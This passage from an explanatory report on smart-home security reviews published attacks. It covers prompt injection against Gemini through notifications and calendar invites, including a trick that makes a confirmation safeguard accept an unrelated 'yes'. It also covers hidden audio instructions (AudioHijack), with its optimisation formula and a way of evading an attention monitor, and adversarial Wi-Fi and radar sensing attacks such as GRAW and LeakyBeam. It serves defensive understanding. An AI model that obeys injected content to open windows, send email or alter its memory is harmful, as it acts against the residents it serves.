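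Nassi and colleagues estimated that a full set of defences would lower the likelihood score to 7/6, or 1.17, just inside the "unlikely" band, which ends at 1.2. They assumed that an attacker would then need expertise in AI, a cluster of graphics processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. Google's defences were not identical to that set, but one of the three researchers got round them by trial and error and reported it in the same month that the first attacks became public.

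### Saying yes to a question nobody heard

*Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), by Or Yair of the security company SafeBreach, describes a new attack that starts with a phone notification. On Android, Gemini can read out notifications from WhatsApp, Slack, text messages and other apps, so anyone who can message the phone can get text into the model's input.

Yair first tried the old delayed trigger, and Gemini refused every time. He then noticed that Gemini would open the window if it first asked whether to do so and the user replied "yes". He concluded that the safeguard probably compared the user's reply with the assistant's last output to see whether a command made sense.

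The attack makes Gemini ask two questions at once. One is whether to open the window, which the resident misses because it is in a language they do not speak or in link text that Gemini does not read aloud. The other is harmless, such as whether the resident is still there. When the resident says yes to the harmless question, the safeguard treats the answer as permission to open the window. SafeBreach calls this Fake Context Alignment.

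Gemini's voice mode makes this easier because it turns on the microphone after asking a question and waits for a reply. People also tend to have notifications read aloud when they cannot look at the screen, for example while driving.

Yair used the attack to control home devices and to start a Zoom call that streamed video from the phone. The Zoom demonstration relied on a redirect from a web address that Google considered safe. He simulated the redirect by pointing the test phone at his own server. A real attacker would need a website with a clean record, which SafeBreach considers easy to get.

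Some effects lasted beyond the conversation. Yair made Gemini remember a false name for the user and set up a task that read out recent messages every evening at eight. The first set of attacks had failed to produce such lasting changes. Gemini's memory belongs to the user's Google account, so SafeBreach warns that a message to someone's phone could also affect their smart speaker, but it does not describe a test of this.

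SafeBreach reported the attack on 17 August 2025. Google confirmed on 14 November that improvements to its content classifier had stopped it. When SafeBreach published the details on 3 June 2026, it relied on Google's confirmation and did not mention running its own retest.

### Whether anyone has done this to a real household

There is no evidence that anyone used the notification attack outside research, according to The Hacker News (2026). When the calendar attack became public, Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* described indirect prompt injection as "exceedingly rare" but hard to defend against.

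The lack of known cases is more reassuring here than for fall detectors, because people notice a window that opens by itself, and the malicious invitation may still be in the calendar when someone investigates. But smaller effects could pass for a glitch. A resident who finds the boiler on, or hears the assistant use the wrong name, has little reason to suspect a message from weeks earlier.

The evidence also covers only some products. Nassi and colleagues tested Google Assistant and Gemini's web and phone apps, and SafeBreach tested Gemini's voice assistant on Android. Neither tested Gemini for Home or Amazon's Alexa+. Consumer Reports found Alexa+ a big step forward for controlling a smart home but did not review how it handled malicious messages. It is unclear how well either product resists prompt injection, and an attacker can do more through an assistant that controls more devices.

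### Instructions hidden in a recording

Newer voice assistants can use an audio-language model, which processes sound directly without first transcribing it. A recording can therefore carry an instruction that never appears as text for a filter to check. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called AudioHijack that hides such instructions in speech, music or other sounds.

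In their scenario, a resident asks an assistant about a recording that someone else has altered, such as a voice note or an online video. The attacker does not know what the resident will ask, so the same recording has to work with many requests. AudioHijack searches for an altered recording x′ that minimises

the average of L(M(x′, c), r) over many requests c + α × D(x′, x with echo) + β × max(κ − A, 0)

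Here M is the model, r is the response the attacker wants and x is the original recording. The first term is small when the model gives that response whatever the resident asks. The second keeps the altered recording close to a version of the original with natural room echo, because people notice extra echo less than hiss. The third adds a penalty whenever A falls below a minimum κ, where A measures how strongly the model's internal weighting (attention) favours the recording over the resident's request.

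An attacker needs white-box access to calculate how to change the recording. The calculation is harder for some models because they convert sound into a fixed set of codes, and a tiny change in the sound usually leaves the code the same, which gives the attacker no gradient to follow. To provide one, Chen and colleagues replaced the choice of code with a smooth approximation during the calculation.

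They tested 13 downloadable models with requests that the search had not used. The attack's average success rate ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the kind of misbehaviour and how they counted success. One model, SpeechGPT, was much harder to attack, with success rates of 15% to 42%. It has only 1,000 sound codes, which probably left less room for fine adjustments.

The misbehaviours included refusing requests, giving false information and using tools without permission. The tools searched the web, downloaded files, listed calendar entries and sent emails. None controlled a home device, although a home command would use the same kind of tool call. One model, Voxtral Mini, often asked for confirmation before sending an email, which reduced the attack's success rate to 59% in the task that combined listing calendar entries and emailing them.

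Altering 15 seconds of a one-minute recording disrupted it in 97% of tests. For a ten-minute recording, the rate was 58%, rising to 89% when 30 seconds were altered. An attacker could therefore hide the instruction in a small part of a podcast.

The evidence does not show that the change is "imperceptible" to residents, because Chen and colleagues did not test it on listeners. They relied on computed measures of sound quality, and compared each altered recording with a version of the original that already had echo added. These measures suggest only that the change is subtle.

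### How far the hidden instructions transfer

Chen and colleagues attacked commercial voice agents by using a downloadable model to make recordings, then sending them to a related model through Microsoft's and Mistral's online services. The table gives the success rates.

| Misbehaviour | Microsoft Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral Voxtral Mini | Mistral Voxtral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saying it cannot hear the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
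| Giving a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Using a tool without permission | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The first two services ran models closely related to those used to make the recordings. Voxtral Small has a different language model from Voxtral Mini but uses the same audio encoder, the part that turns sound into features. Sharing the encoder was enough for many attacks to transfer, but attacks that had to reproduce an exact web address rarely did.

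These rates are higher than an attacker could expect from new recordings, because Chen and colleagues sent only recordings that had already worked on the downloadable model. An attacker also needs access to the target model or a closely related one. In AI Nexus Daily's *Voice AI Systems Are Vulnerable to Hidden Audio Attacks* (2026), a reprint of an IEEE Spectrum article, Meng Chen, the study's lead author, says closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are much harder to attack but often contain public components. Microsoft responded that the study had tested the model directly and that finished applications can add further protection.

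In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection*, Hou, He and colleagues tested five models against four kinds of attack and found large differences in how easily the models followed malicious audio. A result for one model is therefore a poor guide to how another company's speaker will respond.

### Whether it works through the air

AudioHijack's published tests used audio files but did not play them in a room. In the article reprinted by AI Nexus Daily, Meng Chen mentions newer, unpublished work that inserted malicious sound into a live voice chat. Eugene Bagdasarian, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, says in the same article that he expects compression and other processing to weaken such attacks in practice.

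The closest published test is in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025). Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues had white-box access to the model Qwen2-Audio and computed four seconds of noise to make it output a chosen phrase, such as "Hey Qwen". They played the noise through a laptop speaker, recorded it on an iPhone and gave the recording to the model.

The attack never succeeded when the noise was prepared without allowing for distortion, or allowing only for time shifts and background noise. Allowing for time shifts and randomly missing frequency bands raised the success rate to 70%, and also allowing for background noise raised it to 100%.

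That 100% comes from ten runs of the model with different random settings, apparently on a single recording, so it is little evidence of how reliably the sound survives repeated playback. The model only had to write the phrase, and no device carried out a command. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not include a real wake-word detector or a password check.

The recorded attack's success fell to zero after simple processing, whether a 20% change in sample rate, full noise reduction or compression with a neural audio codec. Milder noise reduction had no effect. An attacker could account for this processing when preparing the attack, as Sadasivan and colleagues did with time shifts, but would first have to know or guess what processing the product uses. So no one has yet demonstrated a hidden instruction that travels through a living room and operates a house.

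The University of Texas at San Antonio (UTSA) describes another attack, in which a video playing on a smart TV reaches a phone's assistant with inaudible commands.

### When the television gives no malicious command at all

An assistant that listens and watches continuously must also ignore speech and movement that only resemble a command or an emergency. A character in a film might tell someone to turn off the lights, or a resident doing yoga might look like someone who has fallen. *PromptShield Home* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats this confusion as a form of prompt injection, even when nobody intends an attack.

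They acted out and recorded short scenes in a home with a smart speaker, lights, cameras and a television. In each of the 17 scored scenes, a system had to choose whether to carry out a proposed action, block it or ask the user. In 14 scenes, the correct choice was to do nothing or at most to ask. The other three, including a fall, required action.

Zhang and colleagues measured the share of the 14 scenes in which a system wrongly acted, and the share of the three in which it correctly acted. The rate at which it failed to act when it should have is 100% minus the second share.

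| System | Wrongly acted (of 14) | Failed to act (of 3) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 0 (0%) | 3 (100%) | 82.4% |
| Conventional detectors, as assumed | 14 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 17.6% |
| Vision model | 0 (0%) | 3 (100%) | 76.5% |
| Vision model with a scene description | 1 (7%) | 3 (100%) | 70.6% |
| Vision model with a speech transcript | 4 (29%) | 3 (100%) | 58.8% |
| Audio-visual model, three versions | 0 or 1 (0% or 7%) | 3 (100%) | 5.9% to 17.6% |
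| Three votes by one model | 1 (7%) | 3 (100%) | 70.6% |
| Three specialist roles | 0 (0%) | 3 (100%) | 82.4% |
| A model judging between two others | 1 (7%) | 2 (67%) | 64.7% |

A system that always refuses gets 14 of 17 scenes right, or 82.4%, while ignoring every genuine command and the fall. The best language-model system got the same score by blocking everything. Accuracy is therefore almost useless here, for the same reason that overall accuracy is a poor measure of a fall detector.

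All nine language-model systems failed to raise the alarm for the fall. Three of them, the versions of the audio-visual model, asked the user instead of blocking the alarm. Zhang and colleagues count asking as not acting. Asking can be a sensible response to a possible fall if the home calls for help when nobody answers. But the audio-visual model had hardly recognised the emergency, since it asked in 82% to 100% of scenes and changed its decision in 16 of the 17 scenes when the runs were repeated.

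The sample is far too small to estimate rates reliably. A system that completed 60% of genuine commands would still fail three in a row about 6% of the time, and one that wrongly acted in 15% of scenes would get through 14 without a mistake about one time in ten. The sample also included only one fall, which was staged. Several of the nine systems used the same vision model, so their shared failure is closer to one observation than to nine.

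Zhang and colleagues wrote down what a conventional detector based on keywords, body position or on-screen text would do in each scene, rather than running one. Every scene contained something that would trigger such a detector, so the comparison shows it wrongly acting in all 14 scenes and also catching the fall.

They calculate that choosing the better of the detectors and the vision model in every scene would give 94.1% accuracy (16 of 17). This is an upper limit, because the chooser would have to know the answer in advance. They suggest using a sensitive physical sensor to detect a possible fall and a language model to filter out false alarms. In their own results, however, the vision model blocked the alarm for the fall, so as a filter it would have cancelled a correct alert.

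Giving the vision model more video frames did not recover the missed actions. With 64 frames or more, it also wrongly carried out an action in a scene it had previously handled correctly, apparently because each frame contained less detail.

Adding a speech transcript made the vision model act wrongly in four scenes instead of none or one. Zhang and colleagues blame errors in the transcripts. Another possible reason is that a transcript doesn't show where the words came from, so a line from the television can look the same as a request from someone on the sofa.

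### What each defence can stop

A filter tries to recognise malicious instructions before the model acts on them. Filters are convenient because residents do not have to do anything, and Google's fix for the notification attack was an improved classifier. But an attacker can keep rewording the message. If a filter stops 99% of variants and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 messages gets through is

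1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A provider can reduce this risk by blocking senders after a few suspicious messages.

Filtering hidden audio is harder. Chen and colleagues warned the model about injected instructions and gave it examples, but this reduced the attack's success rate by less than 7 percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour. Asking the model to check its own response against the request caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless responses.

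Monitoring the model's attention worked much better, catching 93% of attacks. Chen and colleagues then tried to evade the monitor by making the recordings draw less of the model's attention. The monitor caught only 69% of these, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 points. This defence also needs access to the model's internals, so a household or an app developer using someone else's online service usually cannot add it.

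Asking residents to confirm an action works even if the filter misses the attack, provided that they know what they are approving. In the notification attack, the model wrote the question, and a plain "yes" approved the action. In a safer design, separate software would name the device and the action in fixed wording, in the resident's language, and accept only an answer to that question. Palacios-Castrillo and colleagues found that smart speakers checked who was talking only during the wake phrase, so a guest or a television might be able to supply a spoken "yes". Asking for confirmation for every lamp would also teach people to agree without listening.

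A more direct defense against mixing instructions with data is to track where each instruction came from. The assistant's software labels emails, invitations and messages as outside content, and the label stays with anything the model produces from them. Nassi and colleagues propose that once the assistant has read outside data, it should need the user's confirmation to start other agents or change its long-term memory. Under this rule, the resident's "thanks" in the calendar attack would not have been enough to open the window.

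The assistant's replies also need the label when they result from labelled content. In the notification attack, Gemini asked the question about the window because of an outsider's message. If the software treats all the assistant's replies as trustworthy, an attacker can use the assistant to remove the label.

Nassi and colleagues also propose processing each request twice, once with the outside data and once without, and checking with the user whenever the resulting actions differ. If a request to read out the week's meetings opened a window only when the calendar was included, the difference would reveal the attack. Some legitimate requests would also trigger a question, such as a request to turn the heating on an hour before the first meeting, because the right action depends on the calendar. Processing each request twice also takes more computing power.

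Limiting permissions is the most predictable defence because it does not depend on recognising an attack. If the assistant has no tool for opening windows, no message can make it open one. Such limits also make the home less convenient to control, which matters more to someone who relies on voice because they cannot easily reach a switch or use an app. For them, requiring strong confirmation may be better than removing the tool.

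The Gemini attacks on home devices needed an assistant that could both read messages from outsiders and control the house, so removing either ability stops them. A resident could let the assistant switch lights but not read notifications, or let it read the calendar but disconnect Google Home. Nassi and colleagues recommend reviewing these permissions, but they also argue that manufacturers cannot leave security to users, most of whom do not know which permissions they have granted.

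## Can Wi-Fi and radar sensing be made to miss a person or a fall?

A Wi-Fi or radar sensor can miss a fall if someone alters the data fed to its model or controls the radio signal it measures. An outsider without access to either can still jam the signal or add false movement, but will find it very hard to remove the effect of a real body on the signal.

### How movement changes a radio signal

A Wi-Fi signal reaches the receiver by several paths at once, some direct and some reflected off walls, furniture and people. The copies strengthen or weaken each other depending on how far each has travelled. Wi-Fi divides its channel into narrow frequencies called subcarriers, and on a subcarrier of frequency f the combined effect is

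H(f) = Σ αₗ × e^(−j2πfτₗ)

where αₗ is the strength of path l and τₗ its travel time. The values of H across all subcarriers and antennas make up the channel state information (CSI). Each packet begins with a preamble, a pattern that both devices know in advance, so the receiver can calculate H by dividing what arrived by what it expected.

At 5 GHz, the wavelength is 6 cm. Suppose the direct signal has a strength of 1 and the reflection from a resident 0.3. If the resident moves 1.5 cm, the reflected path can change by up to 3 cm, or half a wavelength, which can take the combined signal from 1.3 to 0.7. Breathing moves the chest less but still produces a faint, regular ripple in the signal.

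A simple motion detector only needs to check whether H varies by more than a threshold. Activity recognition uses much more of the signal. *SecureSense* (Yang, Zou and Xie, 2022) recorded 114 subcarriers on each of three antenna pairs at 500 moments, giving its neural network 171,000 numbers per activity. The lower-back fall detector described earlier used 300, so an attacker here can combine the effects of small changes to far more numbers.

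A radar sensor transmits a signal and listens for its echo. In a common design, the transmitted frequency rises steadily at a rate S. An echo from an object R metres away returns after 2R/c seconds, where c is the speed of light, and by then the radar is transmitting a higher frequency. The difference between the two frequencies,

Δf = 2RS/c

gives the distance. Changes in the echo from one sweep to the next give the speed. Software arranges the results in frames with distance on one axis and speed on the other, and a model reads a series of frames much like a short video.

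### What homes use it for

Internet providers can add Wi-Fi sensing to equipment that customers already have. CableLabs (2026) describes the home gateway as a natural sensing platform, and the standards body IEEE finalised 802.11bf, a standard for Wi-Fi sensing, in 2025. In August 2026, Comcast began offering motion detection at no extra charge to internet customers with its advanced gateways, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Comcast rolls out new AI home-security system for internet users* (2026). The feature, which customers have to opt in to, detects changes in the signals between the gateway and other Wi-Fi devices. Comcast executives say it does not identify people.

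Comcast's *WiFi Motion* page does not guarantee the feature's performance, and describes it as neither a home security service nor professionally monitored. The feature works only where strong signals travel between the gateway and the chosen devices. Comcast's *WiFi Motion FAQs* recommend devices that stay in one place and never go to sleep. A visitor could therefore create a blind spot by unplugging one of the chosen devices, such as a printer.

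Alarm companies want to rely more on Wi-Fi sensing. In February 2026, ADT announced that it had bought the Wi-Fi sensing company Origin AI for $170 million, and it expects the first products in 2027. It plans to use the technology to verify that a person is present and to add context to alarms, which could reduce false alarms. Parks Associates' *ADT Buys Origin AI* also reports an agreement with the alarm company Verisure to bring the technology to millions of monitored homes. If a monitoring centre trusts a Wi-Fi reading of "nobody there" over a door contact, an attacker who makes the Wi-Fi sensor miss a burglar can also make a correct alarm from the door look false.

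Origin's products for older people include fall detection, according to the Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Origin Wireless, Inc*. Radar sensors such as the Aqara FP400 also offer fall detection. None of the experiments below tested these products.

### Editing the data before the model reads it

Most studies on fooling radio sensing change the recorded signal in software. Yang and colleagues assume the attacker has broken into the sensing device or the link that carries its data to a server. They recorded six activities, including falling, with two TP-Link routers in a laboratory, then altered every recorded value by the same small amount in the direction that most increased the model's error.

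The unprotected model recognised 96.6% of the original recordings. Changes of 0.1 on the model's scale reduced its accuracy to 35.6%, and changes of 0.3 reduced it to 4.5%. Random noise with a weight of 1.0 reduced it to 76.9%. The attacker also needs to alter much of the signal. In a separate test on identifying people, altering a single subcarrier hardly affected accuracy, but altering one antenna's data reduced it from 90.8% to 49.5% at the largest setting.

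A radio signal in a real room cannot change this freely. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes measured how much this limit matters in the latest version of their study, which covers five types of model and four public datasets. Two datasets record activities, and two are used to identify people. In each pair, one dataset comes from a laboratory and the other from commercial devices in places such as homes and offices.

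The attacker alters the CSI after the receiver has extracted it, using perturbations with 0.01% to 32% of the signal's power. The constrained version of the attack adjusts each perturbation to resemble changes a wireless channel could produce. Neighbouring subcarriers must change together, changes over time must be smooth, and changes across antennas must be related. The attack then scales the perturbation back to the permitted power.

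The table gives average success rates against activity recognition, where any wrong label counts.

| Attack | Laboratory, unconstrained | Laboratory, constrained | Homes and offices, unconstrained | Homes and offices, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 53.5% | 27.1% | 75.4% | 19.3% |
| Transfer from another model | 8.8% | 3.5% | 14.4% | 5.0% |
| Universal perturbation | 59.1% | 30.3% | 72.3% | 20.5% |

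The universal attack appears to match the white-box attack only because the attacks were tested at different power levels. The first two rows average over four perturbation sizes, including very small ones, while the universal perturbation always had 10% of the signal's power. Calculating a universal perturbation also requires the model's gradients, although Gopalakrishnan and Hailes class the attack as black-box. The transfer row is therefore the best guide to what an outsider could do, though it still assumes a surrogate trained on the same dataset and a way to edit the CSI.

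The constraints also make the attack slower to calculate. Against one model, the time per recording rose from 11.5 to 47.3 milliseconds, while the success rate fell from 98.4% to 30.3%. The lower success rate is more important than the extra time. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes count that time as a burden on the attacker, but a twentieth of a second will not deter anyone who has prepared the attack in advance.

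This result is only an estimate of what would happen in a room, because no signal was transmitted. The constraints on the attack approximate the wireless channel and leave out much of the receiver's processing. A real attack might be less effective than estimated, or more effective if the attacker used a better search method.

### Whether a simpler model is safer

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes conclude that larger models are not necessarily more robust. The success rates below are averages over the constrained and unconstrained attacks on activity recognition.

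| Model | Parameters (millions) | White-box, laboratory | White-box, homes and offices | Universal, laboratory | Universal, homes and offices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP (simple layered network) | 11.2–96.0 | 4.2% | 29.0% | 34.3% | 46.4% |
| LeNet (small image network) | 0.6–3.3 | 45.6% | 50.2% | 26.6% | 38.6% |
| BiLSTM (sequence network) | 0.9–11.9 | 33.3% | 49.4% | 46.8% | 65.3% |
| ResNet18 (deep image network) | 11.2 | 57.8% | 63.0% | 57.6% | 56.0% |
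| TimeSformer (transformer) | 1.5–8.1 | 60.6% | 45.2% | 58.1% | 25.6% |

The MLP resisted white-box attacks best. It has the simplest structure but also the most parameters in most cases, so the result is not evidence for using small models. Against universal perturbations, LeNet did better than the MLP on both datasets, and the transformer was the most vulnerable model in the laboratory but the least vulnerable in homes and offices. A manufacturer could not choose a safe design from this table without testing its own product.

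Identifying people seems much harder to disrupt than recognizing activities, with average white-box attack success rates of 2% to 8%. Some of the difference may come from how success was defined. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes tested identification with attacks that had to produce a particular wrong person, while an attack on activity recognition succeeded if it produced any wrong answer.

### What training against attacks gains

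In adversarial training, developers generate perturbed recordings and teach the model to label them correctly. Formally, they choose the model parameters θ that minimise

the average of max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), with δ no larger than a set limit

where L measures the error and y is the right label. The inner step finds the most damaging perturbation for each recording, and the outer step adjusts the model to withstand it.

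Yang and colleagues also train the model to give nearly the same probabilities for a recording and its altered versions. Across seven settings, from no attack to changes of 0.3, their method averaged 92.6% accuracy, compared with 83.4% for the best ordinary adversarial training and 34% for the unprotected model. Accuracy on unaltered recordings rose slightly, to 98.1%. Training took about three times as long, but the finished model ran at the same speed.

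These figures probably overstate how well the defence works, because each test perturbation was calculated in a single step. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes used 200 steps and ten restarts against their own adversarially trained models, with perturbations at 10% of the signal's power.

| Defence | Data | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Laboratory activities | 95.2% | 36.3% |
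| Adversarial training | Activities in homes and offices | 84.4% | 9.0% |
| Randomized smoothing | Laboratory activities | 93.7% | 28.6% |
| Randomized smoothing | Activities in homes and offices | 77.8% | 22.5% |

Without an attack, the undefended models had scored about 97% and 87% on a slightly different measure, so adversarial training lowered scores by roughly two or three percentage points. Under attack in homes and offices, the adversarially trained models were right 9% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among five activities. This was a severe test, because the perturbations used in training had only a tenth as much power as those in the attack.

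Randomized smoothing repeatedly adds noise to the input and chooses the label that the model gives most often. It can also certify that no change to the input below a calculated size will alter the answer. For laboratory activities, the average certified accuracy was 82.1%, while accuracy under attack was 28.6%. Both figures can be true only if the certificate covers smaller changes than the attack used. A manufacturer that advertised the 82.1% figure without stating the size of the changes it covers would mislead its customers.

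### Early and later work on radar

The best-known radar experiment in smart home research used hand gestures, not falls. In *Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability*, Ozbulak, Vandersmissen and colleagues (2021) used 2,347 recordings of nine people making six gestures, such as a swipe or a thumbs-up. They identified three points where an attacker could interfere: when the radar produces its frames, while the frames travel to a server in the home, and just before they enter the model. In their experiments, they edited the frames digitally.

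When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, the attacks produced the chosen wrong gesture in 97% to 100% of cases. When the attacker had to use a surrogate model, the rate ranged from 18% to 79%, and was highest when the surrogate had the same design as the target and was trained on similar data.

The gesture-recognition model took 50 frames as input, so the software padded shorter recordings with a standard frame showing no gesture. Ozbulak and colleagues changed only this padding, and the model still gave the answer they had chosen in 74% to 84% of white-box tests and 25% to 68% of the others. An attacker can calculate the false padding once and reuse it. A fall detector that pads short events could have the same weakness, which developers can avoid by making the model ignore padding.

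The 2025 survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* lists a 2023 universal attack on activity recognition with millimetre-wave (short-wavelength) radar. That attack also edits the model's input. *Securing Contrastive mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition against Adversarial Label Flipping* (2026) deals with poisoning through wrong labels on training recordings. The survey also lists several attacks that transmit or reflect real radar signals, but many of these target car radar. Car radar detects large objects at a distance, so successful attacks on it are weak evidence about a sensor meant to detect someone on a bathroom floor.

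### Changing the signal in the room

An attacker who cannot reach the data has to interfere with the radio signal. The crudest method is jamming. The attacker can transmit noise, as burglars might do against wireless alarms, or keep the channel busy, since Wi-Fi devices wait for a clear channel before transmitting. The sensor then receives no packets and has nothing to measure. This also interrupts the household's internet connection, so someone may notice. As with a jammed door contact, jamming is dangerous if the product treats missing data as a sign that nothing happened.

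If an attacker replays an old Wi-Fi transmission, the receiver measures the path the replayed signal takes now, so an occupied room does not look empty. To make it look empty, the attacker would have to insert old channel state information (CSI) from the empty room into the data link, which is false data injection. With radar, by contrast, an attacker can return a delayed copy of the radar's own signal. A delay of 20 nanoseconds makes an object appear 3 metres farther away.

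*A Survey of Wireless Sensing Security from a Role-Based View* (2024) describes attacks that control an object's apparent distance and speed by adding separate offsets to the radar's signal. Faking the object's direction is harder, though a system called RF-Protect has done so to protect privacy in homes. Against Wi-Fi sensing, an attack called WiAdv imitates gestures using radios that transmit and receive at the same time.

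These methods add a false reflection but usually leave the resident's real one in place, so they are better suited to faking a person's presence than to hiding someone. A harasser could use them to set off an alarm repeatedly. A burglar trying to avoid detection would also need to cover or overpower the reflection from their own body.

The Wi-Fi preamble gives an attacker more control. If the router sends x + b instead of the expected preamble x, the receiver, unaware of the change, calculates

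H′ = H × (x + b) / x = H × (1 + b/x)

If an attacker raises the preamble by 40% on one subcarrier, that part of the channel looks 40% stronger. The same factor applies to every antenna on the receiver, so the attacker cannot set each antenna's reading separately.

### GRAW, an attack from the router

*Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection* (Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAW, a system that uses this effect and is intended to protect residents. The router disrupts any device secretly using its signals to recognise what people are doing. The same technique would disrupt a fall detector that residents want.

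In earlier attacks of this kind, the attacker needed to know when the target's recording window began and how long it lasted. GRAW works without this information. Kim and colleagues first train a surrogate model on labelled CSI recordings and calculate perturbations for whole activities. They then train a second network to imitate those perturbations from only the five most recent CSI measurements. During the attack, the router feeds its latest measurements to that network and changes the preamble up to 50 times a second.

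GRAW needs recordings of the relevant activities to train the surrogate, but no information about the target model, its recording window or its sampling rate. Kim and colleagues tested it on seven models with data from five environments, and it reduced all of them to the accuracy of random guessing. It also worked when they trained it in one setting and tested it in another, including one where walls blocked the direct signal.

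Most of these tests applied the perturbations to recorded data, but a live test used software-defined radios, which let researchers control the transmitted signal directly. GRAW succeeded more than 50% of the time with a perturbation 4 decibels weaker than the signal, while 99.7% of data packets still arrived correctly.

The success rate has an unusual definition here:

(accuracy before − accuracy during the attack) / accuracy before

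A rate of 50% therefore means that accuracy fell by half, for example from 90% to 45%, not that the sensor missed half of all falls.

The ratio of −4 decibels is also a large change. Kim and colleagues define it by amplitude, so the usual conversion, 10^(−4/20), gives 63% of the preamble's amplitude, or 40% of its power. Internet traffic still gets through because GRAW leaves the data after the preamble unchanged, although the receiver needs an accurate preamble to decode that data. At −3 decibels, the share of packets arriving correctly fell to 96.3%, with the errors concentrated in a few badly damaged packets.

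Fall detection was especially vulnerable. At −3 decibels, one model's accuracy on recorded falls dropped almost to 0%, while its accuracy on running dropped much less. In another dataset, the models labelled most altered recordings as "turn". The perturbation seems to push a model towards whichever label it is biased towards, so a model biased towards "fall" might raise false alarms instead of missing falls. A family cannot tell from an average success rate across activities whether to expect missed falls or false alarms.

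Ordinary Wi-Fi chips do not let software rewrite the preamble, even on routers running open-source firmware. So someone who has guessed the router's password cannot run GRAW on it, but can still disconnect the fall detector or block its alert. Kim and colleagues hope that manufacturers will build GRAW into routers. A home would then need a way to exempt its own fall detector, a problem that Kim and colleagues leave for future work.

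### Hiding a person from a presence detector

Most home Wi-Fi sensing detects movement rather than identifying activities, and GRAW would probably do little to help a burglar avoid detection by such a system. The attack constantly changes the preamble, which makes the channel state information (CSI) vary. Motion detectors use that variation to detect movement, so the likely result is a false alarm in an empty house.

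To hide a moving person, the router would have to cancel the changes that their body causes. If the CSI in the empty room is H₀ and the burglar changes it to H, the formula above gives the necessary alteration as

b/x = H₀/H − 1

If the burglar weakens a subcarrier from 1.0 to 0.7, the router has to raise the preamble there by 43%. It also has to keep adjusting as the burglar moves, because Kim and colleagues calculate that the channel stays roughly constant for only about 20 milliseconds when someone walks at 1.5 metres a second. The router can estimate H from packets it receives within that time, so cancellation is possible in principle with a single receiving antenna. With two or more, the burglar's body changes the signal at each antenna differently, and one alteration cannot correct them all.

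A motionless person may be easier to hide. Detectors find them by the regular changes their breathing makes in the signal, and added noise could mask those changes without looking like someone walking. A presence sensor might then turn off the heating while someone is asleep, or report an empty room when a resident has collapsed. None of the studies above tested either attack on a presence detector.

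### Detecting who is home from outside

The signals a home sensor uses to detect a resident also leave the house. An outsider can use them to detect people inside without having to fool any system. Unlike inferring residents' routines from encrypted traffic, this can work even when people are not using a device.

*Through Wall People Localization Exploiting Radio Windows* (2013) reports detecting people as they crossed the line between a Wi-Fi transmitter indoors and receivers outside. With two receivers, the method detected both the crossings and their direction with close to 100% accuracy. *Et Tu Alexa?* (2018) describes a single passive receiver that could be used to find which room people were in if the attacker had a rough floor plan. This method failed where thick concrete walls blocked the signal.

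Walls also distort the signal's fine detail, which limits how far away this works. *Lend Me Your Beam* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to avoid that distortion. Modern routers aim their signal at each device, a technique called beamforming. To help the router aim, the device measures the channel and sends back a compressed description of it, which Wi-Fi does not encrypt. Anyone who receives the packet intact gets the measurement as it was made inside the house.

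LeakyBeam, an attack by Xiao and colleagues, detects moving people from large variations and still people from a breathing rhythm. They tested it with an ordinary laptop on eight routers in nine layouts. Using 30-second samples from 20 metres away, it detected 82.7% of occupied homes and recognised 96.7% of empty ones. Without the breathing check, it detected only 57.9% of occupied homes.

In a separate comparison with one router, LeakyBeam was correct about 88% of the time at 20 metres, but its accuracy fell sharply at 25 metres because the laptop no longer received the packets. A better antenna could extend the range. At 5 metres, an older method that measures the CSI directly through the wall was no better than guessing.

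These rates suit a stalker better than a burglar. Suppose that a house is occupied 70% of the times someone checks. When LeakyBeam reports a person, the chance that somebody is home is

(0.7 × 0.827) / (0.7 × 0.827 + 0.3 × 0.033) ≈ 98%

When it reports an empty house, the chance that the house is really empty is

(0.3 × 0.967) / (0.3 × 0.967 + 0.7 × 0.173) ≈ 71%

A burglar who relied on the second reading would find someone home nearly three times in ten. Repeating the test would help only if its errors were independent, and they may not be, because a resident asleep in a distant bedroom may go undetected all night. A robot vacuum can make an empty home seem occupied, because its movement can look like a person's.

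Wi-Fi signals can also reveal who is moving. Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology identified people who carried no Wi-Fi device, according to Dumé (2025) in *Is your WiFi spying on you?*. James reports 99% accuracy in *Researchers identify people through ordinary Wi-Fi routers with 99 percent accuracy*, but a model first needs recordings of the people it is to recognise, so a passer-by could not use it to name a stranger. A neighbour or former partner has more opportunity to collect these recordings. The Karlsruhe team wants privacy safeguards added to the 802.11bf standard.

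Xiao and colleagues propose that routers scramble the beamforming measurements with a changing random transformation that only the router can reverse. Phones and speakers would need no changes, but residents could not install this protection themselves because router manufacturers would have to add it.

Someone with the right login can see movement in a home without any radio equipment. Schneier notes in *Wireless Routers as Motion Detectors* that Comcast's app shows live movement and a feed of recent activity, and that Comcast may disclose motion data to third parties without further notice, for example in connection with law enforcement.

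## Can cameras, face recognition and robot vacuums be deceived?

Researchers and consumer groups have fooled a home camera, some face-recognition locks and a robot vacuum, mostly with printed pictures or cardboard. Specially designed patches and clothing can hide a person from detection software in tests, but they often stop working when the distance, the angle or the software changes.

### From movement to an alert

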